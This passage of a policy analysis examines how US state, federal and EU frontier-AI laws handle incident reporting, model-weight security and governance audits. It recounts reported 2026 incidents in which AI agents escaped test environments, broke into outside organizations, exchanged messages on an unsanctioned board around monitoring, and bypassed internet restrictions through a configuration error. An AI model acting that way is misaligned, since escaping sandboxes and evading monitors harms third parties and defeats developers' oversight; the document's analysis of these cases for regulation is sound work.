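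California's drafters foresaw that a model might hack someone by itself, but they covered this only as a possible cause of a catastrophe, and smaller attacks don't have their own category.

None of the three texts counts a fall in a company's equity value as property damage. A hack that cut a company's market value by $1 billion therefore wouldn't reach the threshold through that loss alone.

Before the March amendment, New York's list of reportable events was broader than California's. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it hadn't yet done so, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of technical or organizational controls. The amendment replaced this list with California's but kept New York's 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's. *New York Finalizes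 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the deadline a marked departure from California's law.

A 2023 Chinese regulation requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. This requirement reflects the systems of its time. It makes sense for a chatbot, whose main product is text, but an agent could break into a server without producing any unlawful content.

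### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026, that an AI agent had compromised its systems. The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests for the test. METR investigated in August and counted about 1,200 agents in the test, about 700 of which joined the attack.

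On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organizations. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their testing environments, while Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report describes misconfigured tests dating back to April. The public learned of the earliest intrusions about three months or more after they happened.

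### Would the developers have had to report them?

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's breach, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the law, considers this a mistake. No court seems to have ruled on the question, but the law's text mostly supports Pho's conclusion.

OpenAI had a duty to report the attack only if at least one of its models was above the compute threshold. Assuming one was, the fact that the attack happened during internal testing doesn't exempt it, because SB 53 asks developers to state whether an incident involved internal use. But the categories for stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, and none of the press accounts mentions anyone being hurt, so neither applies.

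The category for catastrophic risk probably doesn't apply either, because its definition includes thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. A regulator might argue that any harm from an unsupervised cyberattack is reportable because such an attack is one of the listed dangers, but that reading would give the thresholds no effect.

The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents deceived OpenAI. METR found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A regulator could say that the agents deceived OpenAI by getting around its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that getting past a barrier isn't the same as deceiving the person who built it. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The regulator would still have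 to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, though hundreds of agents attacking a real company would be decent evidence of that risk.

The deception argument is weaker for Anthropic's intrusions. If a misconfigured test let a model reach real computers, the model may have treated them as part of the exercise, in which case it didn't deceive anybody.

| Text | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Anthropic's three intrusions |
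|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Probably not reportable, unless the agents' conduct was deceptive | Probably not reportable |
| RAISE Act before the amendment | Probably reportable as a failure of controls | Probably reportable as a failure of controls |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable as a loss of control | Unclear |
| EU code | Depends on how serious the harm was | Depends on how serious the harm was |

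These are readings of the texts rather than rulings, and they assume each text was in force. The New York State Legislature lists the RAISE Act as taking effect on January 1, 2027. The lack of injuries doesn't rule out a serious incident under the EU AI Act, because the Act's definition also includes serious harm to property.

The FRONTIER Act would have been clearer if it had defined "loss of control". Common Dreams reported that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to that phrase in coverage of the Hugging Face breach. She thought it confused autonomy with faulty incentives on a task the models had been told to do. Her point is a reasonable description of the technology, but a developer could use it to argue that there was nothing to report. Legislators could avoid the dispute by asking whether a model acted on systems its developer hadn't authorized it to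 use. Both companies' break-ins would meet that test, whatever the models were trying to do, and so would a similar break-in by a later model.

Officials have had to use other means to get information and enforce safety. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On November 16, California sued the company, alleging that it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and doesn't mention SB 53. That omission is only weak evidence that the reporting duty didn't apply, since the state's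 main complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### When the deadline starts

The deadlines would have worked for agents if the list had covered what the agents did. Counting from July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23 under a 72-hour rule and on August 4, 22 days after the attack ended, under California's 15-day rule. The August 4 deadline is soon enough for the state to learn from an accident, but too late for it to warn other companies that the same agents might attack.

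On July 20, OpenAI knew only that its agents were the likely attackers. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and a lawyer could argue that OpenAI discovered it only when it confirmed the cause. New York and the FRONTIER Act count from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident sooner than either deadline would have required, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and people were waiting for an explanation. Anthropic's case is a better test of a reporting deadline. If Anthropic found the April intrusion on July 28, it could have met a 72-hour deadline by reporting on July 30, even though the intrusion was months old. None of the American deadlines limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

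New models could make incidents harder to notice, because companies can run more agents for longer, which leaves more records to search. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. If that is true, a shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI hadn't recognized that it had anything to report.

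OpenAI has proposed a partial solution. In August it asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might miss an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any confidential data. A legislature could write the duty more broadly and require developers to search the records of each high-risk test within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

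### Near misses and hazards

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. It distinguishes four stages of an accident. A hazard is a dangerous condition in a system, such as a weakness in the isolation of a test environment. A situation arises when the hazard meets the outside world, for instance when a company runs a capable hacking agent in that environment. The result is a near miss if the agent gets out but does no damage, and a harm event if it breaks into another company.

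Under these definitions, Hugging Face suffered a harm event, but it probably didn't count as an incident of any kind under SB 53. The main remedy is to require developers to report near misses, so that regulators could learn about escapes before one caused serious damage. If regulators passed on the warning, other developers could check for the same weakness. This requirement would also depend less on guessing how future models will cause harm, because a model that leaves its authorized systems has done something wrong whether it then steals data, sends money or does nothing.

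Including near misses would greatly increase the number of reports. If every attempt by an agent to leave its test environment counted as a near miss, and each of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test had tried once, that test alone would have produced 1,200 reports. Suppose developers sent an office 5,000 reports a year, and 50 of them revealed a weakness that other companies shared. At half an hour per report, officials could read all 5,000 in 2,500 hours, or little more than one full-time job. If they spent two days investigating each one, they would need about 40 full-time staff.

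Heavy penalties would increase over-reporting, because a company that risks a fine of $1 million a day would sensibly report anything its lawyers were unsure about. A rise in the number of reports would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies were running more agents.

Legislators can reduce the number of reports by requiring one per test instead of one per agent. They could also limit mandatory reporting to cases in which a model reaches the open internet or someone else's computers without permission. Both companies would then have had to report their break-ins, but an attempt that the test environment blocked wouldn't count. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News, and an office could investigate that many thoroughly.

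Hazards and blocked attempts are better suited to voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim warn that systems for learning from accidents and systems for punishing them often need opposite designs, because people are less willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. AI companies could have a similar program for their engineers, separate from the office that imposes penalties. But a company under commercial pressure can choose not to take part.

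SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The legislature could require each summary to include the number and kinds of near misses since the last one. Officials would then get regular information about near misses without a separate report on each event, though three months is too long to wait for a warning about an active attack.

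Taking reports from victims more seriously would also help. Hugging Face knew about the July attack several days before OpenAI realized that its agents were involved. Wei and Heim found that other industries often learn more by collecting reports from several groups. For example, a study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the aviation authority's reporting systems, with at least ten other systems supplementing the main one. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all let members of the public report critical safety incidents. But officials must review the reports that developers send and only "may" review those from the public. They could therefore ignore a report from a company that an AI agent had just attacked, even if the agent's developer hadn't yet noticed the attack.

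## Organizational security

Organizational security is the set of measures a company takes to control who can access its models and what they can do with that access. It is meant to prevent the theft of model weights, which SB 53 requires a developer to report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Most of these measures apply to people, computers and buildings, so a developer can keep them when it replaces a model. But they can still go out of date as attackers improve and models become more valuable to steal. In 2026, OpenAI also found that an intruder could be one of its own models.

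### What a developer protects

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense and can run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief can also leave out the developer's filters and train the model to stop refusing requests, so one theft can undo several other safeguards.

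Developers also protect their training code and research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they are one very large body of data that few people need to read directly. Developers must also control internal access, meaning the accounts and tools that employees and AI agents use to run or change a model.

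The main controls are much older than frontier AI. Access limits let researchers use a model through software that stops them from copying the weights. Separation of duties requires a second person to approve sensitive actions, such as moving the weights to another server. Logs record who did what and can't be edited afterwards. Hardware protection includes confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted in memory while it works with them. Vetting includes background checks and, in the strictest companies, occasional tests of employees' integrity.

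These controls work the same way for any model's weights. A rule that two people must approve every copy, for example, doesn't need to change when a new model comes out.

Controls that depend on the size of the model are less stable. One of RAND's stricter measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 800 gigabytes, and the limit is one megabyte per second. A thief would need more than nine days to copy the weights, which gives the security team time to notice. If a later model does equally well with 40 billion parameters of one byte each, the thief needs only 11 hours. RAND expected frontier models to keep growing, which would make such limits more effective. But a small, efficient model that falls below a compute threshold is also quicker to steal.

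### RAND's five levels

RAND based its scale on five classes of attacker, sorted by skill and resources. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees or storming the building. For each method and class, they estimated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods were realistic only for the two strongest classes, so a company that expects weaker attackers can leave out defenses against those eight.

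| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures added | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 26 | Encrypted weights, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | 40 | Hardware security keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 40 | Software that prevents copying, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | About 41 | Hardware limits on output, integrity tests for staff |
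| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 17 | Weights on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, so SL5 has about 164 in total. They cover storage, buildings, software, suppliers, staff and testing, because a company with an excellent network defense can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure server. Many of the measures added at higher levels are stricter versions of earlier ones. For example, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

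The number of measures a level adds is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach. SL5 adds the fewest, yet RAND concluded in 2024 that it wasn't currently possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says, more optimistically, that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technologies. But those facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software and limited connections to the outside. They might suit a government agency, but a company that revises its models every week would find them very hard to work in.

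The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top levels ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would stop anybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a leading state. A regulator deciding whether a company had reached SL4 would face the same disagreement.

### Company frameworks and the EU code

By December 2025, 11 of the 12 developer frameworks that METR surveyed covered the security of model weights. Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels (SL), recommending security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic instead listed the kinds of attackers it meant to stop, including criminal groups, terrorist organizations and corporate spies.

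The EU's code of practice also defines security in terms of attackers. Signatories must set a "security goal" that specifies whom their measures should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. In choosing the goal, they must consider their models' current and expected capabilities. The code also lists particular measures, but a signatory may replace one with another that achieves the same objective. SB 53 is looser because it doesn't set a minimum standard. It requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

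Actual security was probably well below the top of the scale. In the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one specialist's estimate, and companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check it. If it is right, many companies weren't ready for a hostile employee, because RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

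### Better models and better attackers

A developer needs stronger security as its models improve, because they become more valuable to steal. A hostile state could gain a lot, for example, from a model that finds unknown flaws in other countries' software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, announced stronger security for the company's research environments. It cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

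Attackers also improve, and RAND's scores described what each class of attacker could do in 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work, writes that he expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. A criminal gang with a good hacking model might soon use methods that RAND thought only states could manage. A company that met SL3 in 2024 and changed nothing would still have every measure on RAND's list, but those measures might no longer stop the gang.

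This makes a fixed set of requirements risky even at RAND's highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which develops that level into a standard for AI data centers, calls for "updateable" standards and describes itself as a first revision.

The security a model needs can decrease over time. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, since a thief would then gain very little by stealing the weaker model. A frontier developer would still need its security team to protect its newer models.

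### NIST's reversal on passwords

Ordinary computer security has a longer history of controls that went out of date. For many years, companies made employees change their passwords every few months, so that a stolen password would stop working at the next change and an attacker trying to crack one would run out of time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped spread the practice with a 2004 guide to electronic authentication.

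Employees who had to change their passwords regularly chose weaker ones and changed them as little as possible, for instance by raising the number at the end. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina studied more than 7,700 old accounts. For 41% of passwords, their program could work out the replacement from the earlier one within three seconds. Forced changes also did little to limit the damage from a theft. If passwords change every 90 days, someone who steals one at a random time can use it for 45 days on average, and most attackers need much less.

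In June 2017, NIST told organizations that they should not require periodic password changes, but should force a change when there was evidence of a compromise. Bill Burr, the main author of NIST's earlier guide, told the Wall Street Journal that year that he regretted much of his advice. In 2025, NIST made the rule against periodic changes stricter by replacing "should not" with "shall not".

Keeping strangers out of accounts was as sound a goal in 2017 as in 2004, and companies still had to check who was logging in. Only the habit of changing passwords every 90 days was wrong, and it was hard to get rid of. In 2024, seven years after NIST reversed its advice, RAND still gave "rotation every several months" as an example of a password rule for SL2. RAND's list drew on many experts and still included an outdated control on the day it came out, so a legislative committee would be unlikely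 to do better.

### A model as the intruder

RAND's five classes of attackers are all people or organizations, but on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had announced stronger security for its research environments 33 days earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says the agent used a configuration error. Human thieves also use such errors, and RAND lists them among its 38 attack methods. None of the press accounts mentions stolen weights.

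OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause.

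OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that takes some effort. Outside reviewers who had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems said in October that they hadn't verified the fixes.

A company can follow a specific security rule and still be vulnerable. RAND's SL2 calls for companies to install security updates within 7 days on personal devices and 21 days on production systems. In the exercise, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. A company could have installed every update on the day it came out and still had the flaw for months.

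Many controls for human insiders also work on agents. A developer can limit an agent's permissions, log its actions and prevent it from copying the weights. The EU code's measures against insiders, written in 2025, already cover models that might copy themselves out of a developer's systems or sabotage its work.

Vetting carries over less well to AI agents. An agent has no employment history to check, and the developer has to test each new model's behavior again, whereas a background check on an engineer is still useful after a new model comes out. Separation of duties can also fail if two copies of the same model approve each other's actions, because whatever leads one copy to break a rule may lead the other to allow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, worked together. Requiring a human to approve the most sensitive actions would help, but it would slow down agents that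 work through the night.

### Controls, levels or attackers

In 2024, a legislature that wanted to make developers protect their model weights could have listed the necessary controls, required one of RAND's security levels, or specified which attackers developers had to stop.

A list of controls would have been the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a company has installed its updates. Some of the controls, such as logging and approval by two people, would have lasted. But if the legislature had copied RAND's examples, it would have required a password rule that NIST had already rejected, and companies could not have followed both the law and the government's own technical advice.

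Requiring SL3 would have worked better only if the statute had used RAND's definition of the level and not its list of measures. RAND says the lists aren't a complete standard and will need corrections. If the statute had incorporated the 2024 list, it would have included the password rule too. If it had automatically adopted later editions, RAND, a private research institute, could have changed the law by revising its report. If it had used only the definition, citing SL3 would have had little advantage over naming the attackers directly.

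A duty to protect weights against criminal groups and insiders would have lasted best, because it doesn't mention passwords and becomes more demanding as criminals get better tools. In 2026, however, a court might have read "insiders" as meaning only people, not AI systems. SB 53's "internal or external parties" may have the same problem. A statute could avoid it by covering unauthorized access by any person or AI system.

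When a law names the attackers a company must defend against, it is hard to tell whether the company complies. A developer whose weights haven't been stolen may just be lucky, and theft can happen despite every sensible precaution. RAND warns that a flexible framework can leave a company insecure even when it follows the instructions. The legislature could reduce this problem by requiring reasonable measures against the named attackers and leaving the current list of controls to guidance. An inspector could then ask a company that departed from the list to explain what it did instead.

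The legislature itself would also have to choose which attackers developers must protect against. In May 2025, shortly before applying its security standard to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but SB 53 would let it narrow its promise this way by publishing an explanation. A legislature could also set the requirement too high. RAND's assessment implies that no developer could have complied with a 2024 statute that demanded protection against the most capable states.

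A statute could require that every frontier model be protected against criminals and insiders, and that models whose theft could lead to mass casualties also be protected against ordinary state operations. Someone would still have to use capability evaluations to decide when a model had reached the second group.

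## Governance review and outside audit

Even with evaluations, filters and security levels in place, someone has to make decisions such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Governance duties regulate how a developer makes those decisions. A law can require the developer to publish a frontier AI framework, name the person who decides, have a board or committee review the decision, protect employees who report problems, and hire an outside auditor. These duties can stay the same for many years because they don't refer to a particular model or test, but a developer can fulfill all of them and still release a dangerous model.

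### Who decides, and on what record

Illinois wrote most of these duties into SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, large developers must have a published framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including security, the internal use of models, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the developers choose themselves. They must review the framework every year and, as in California, publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

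The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The developer would have to carry out this review even if the methods changed, for example from simulated network attacks in 2028 to tests in 2032 that nobody has invented yet.

The law requires a developer to describe its internal governance and an auditor to assess whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to put it into practice. It doesn't require a named executive to approve a release or a board committee to review it. A legislature could require a named executive to sign each release decision and list the evidence behind it. A signature wouldn't improve a bad decision, but after an accident, investigators would know whom to ask and which test results that person had seen.

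Whistleblower protection matters most when the people in charge ignore that evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the new law protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential ways to report them. An earlier version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly would have required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The Act defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed that the company had skipped a test might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

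### Evidence from other industries

Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer described it in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), with examples from food safety, industrial accidents and pollution. They divided a company's work into three stages, planning, acting and producing results, and noted that a regulator can intervene at any of them. For example, a regulator can make a factory install a certain filter, limit how much pollution leaves the chimney, or make the factory study its own processes and write a plan to pollute less.

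Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning rules make the most sense when companies differ a lot and the regulator can't easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. Developers design their models and filters differently, and nobody can count the catastrophes a framework has prevented. But the difficulty of measuring results also makes it hard to tell a good plan from mere paperwork.

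In pollution control, researchers could at least measure whether planning requirements worked. Fourteen US states had passed laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, but generally not to carry out the plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes in toxic releases at about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. The laws were associated with a reduction of about 30%.

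That is a large effect for a duty to write a plan, but it seems to have faded after about six years. One possible reason is that factories made the cheap improvements first, leaving fewer for later plans. The data also have limits, since factories reported their own releases and could drop out of the data if they used less of a chemical than the reporting threshold. Releases were counted in pounds, regardless of how poisonous the chemical was. States that passed planning laws may also have differed from the others in ways that the comparison missed.

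The result is a decent argument for requiring AI developers to plan, but they may benefit less from planning than the factories did. A factory that wastes fewer chemicals saves money, so its owner has a reason to carry out the plan, whereas an AI developer that delays a model loses revenue. A state can also check each year whether toxic releases have fallen, but the weaknesses of an AI framework may not show until there is an accident.

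### What the frameworks promised

Companies' early frameworks were thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them for the nonprofit SaferAI. They derived 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company on every criterion, with quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. The median total was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

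They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. It was 51% overall, but it varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the highest ceiling because companies can borrow practices from other industries, while parts of risk analysis for frontier AI still have to be developed. If so, governance duties are good candidates for legislation. At least one company had already adopted most of the practices, so they were feasible, but the low median shows that most companies weren't adopting them voluntarily. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven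 of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a careless one could score well by copying its competitors' promises. Applying the criteria also requires judgment, and they hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones.

The vague wording is a bigger problem for legislators than the low totals. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it often wasn't clear who had the final decision. California and Illinois require each developer to follow its own framework, but a developer that promises only to consider a pause can comply without pausing. Fining developers for breaking their commitments also gives them a reason to word those commitments more vaguely.

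### A withdrawn promise and a canceled release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a firmer promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The policy sorted models into levels by capability and set safeguards for each level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

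The promise lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation. The new version relies on published goals, which Anthropic calls a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review.

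People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee writing in a personal capacity pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic was replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself found reasonable. Both can be right, because the old promise was never binding but was specific enough for outsiders to notice if Anthropic broke it.

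Anthropic kept the procedure when it rewrote its framework. It still publishes the framework, so people can compare the new version with the old one. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic moved the target date for one stage of its long-term security research from May 15 to September 30, and explained on the same page that it was using the resources for other security work. It shares the unredacted roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

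But the text of a framework can change more often than the models it covers. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 8, 2026. Five came out that year, at intervals of 27 to 43 days, while new Opus models came out every ten or eleven weeks. The version numbers suggest most of the changes were small. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for the small revisions in April and May, but its list of versions shows none for the larger rewrite in February.

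A duty to publish a framework and explain changes would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. A statute that required all developers to pause in the same circumstances might have, because it would also have bound Anthropic's American competitors and so removed part of the company's reason for dropping the promise. The legislature would have needed a definition of adequate safeguards that still made sense after several generations of models. Anthropic's own safety levels would have been a poor choice, since the company rewrote that system in less than three years.

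OpenAI's internal review had a more visible effect. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

This is only one case, and the circumstances were unusual because news of the decision came during OpenAI's 11-day pause in training its most capable models. A company under less scrutiny might have released the model with a warning. The review also depended on a current test of how agents behave. If OpenAI had checked only whether GPT-6.1 Astra refused harmful requests, it might have found nothing wrong.

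A legal duty to review the evidence would have allowed either decision. If OpenAI had looked at the same results, written down its reasons and released the model anyway, it would have fulfilled the duty, unless its own framework ruled the release out.

### Following the plan, or having a good one

An outside auditor can check whether a developer did what its framework promised, and can also judge whether the framework was good enough. A developer may pass the first check but fail the second. Suppose a company promised in January 2026 to test each model on an undefended computer network, and to add safeguards if the model took the network over. If it ran the test every time and acted on the results, it would pass a compliance audit in 2028, even though the test had been out of date since April 2026, when a model first completed one like it.

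Illinois's audit requirement is mainly about compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an auditor every year to report whether they have substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, explain any material deviations, and assess their internal controls. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

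Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works as intended. An audit could find that a developer promised to test every model but skipped one, or that the executive responsible for safety had no power to stop a launch. It would be much less useful if the developer's framework promised very little.

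The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but Illinois officials get only a redacted copy of the report, even on request. If the developer classified an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, the state might know only that something had been removed and the reason the developer gave.

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require both kinds of audit. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, federally licensed independent verification organizations would judge adequacy.

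| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the law and its own framework? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Developers covered | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
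| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| License for the auditor | No | No | Yes |

All three apply only to developers above the compute threshold. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it had any revenue, and so avoid the assessment of adequacy. It would also avoid the federal compliance audit for the same reason. King would make meeting either of the two conditions enough for a developer to be covered.

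*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress passed it, the Illinois audit might not last long, because the bill aims to override SB 315 and other state laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

### A yardstick for adequacy

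Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In a simple form, with one possible catastrophe, the test is

B > p · H

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of the catastrophe after mitigation, and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $40 billion and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. The model passes if p is below 0.4%. A verifier that estimated p at 0.1% would approve the model, and one that estimated it at 1% would not.

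The formula doesn't name a model or a benchmark, so Congress could leave it unchanged for decades. But every number in it depends on the current model. To estimate p, a verifier would need to know what the model can do, how well its filters work and how easily a thief could copy its weights. Current evidence often can't settle a tenfold disagreement. In biology, for instance, question sets and laboratory trials have given conflicting results. Stelling and colleagues also found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so a verifier would get little help from the companies' frameworks.

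The test also lets developers skip safeguards worth far more than they cost, whether or not new models appear. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected harm in the example is $10 billion and the model passes easily. A $10 million filter that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the developer could pass without it. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard whose expected benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

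The bill keeps technical benchmarks out of the statute. To get a license, a verifier must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them current. If new information or a change in a model invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the verifier must tell the government and the developer within seven days. This seven-day notice matters because Anthropic, at its recent pace, would release two or three Opus models between six-monthly reports and about five between yearly audits.

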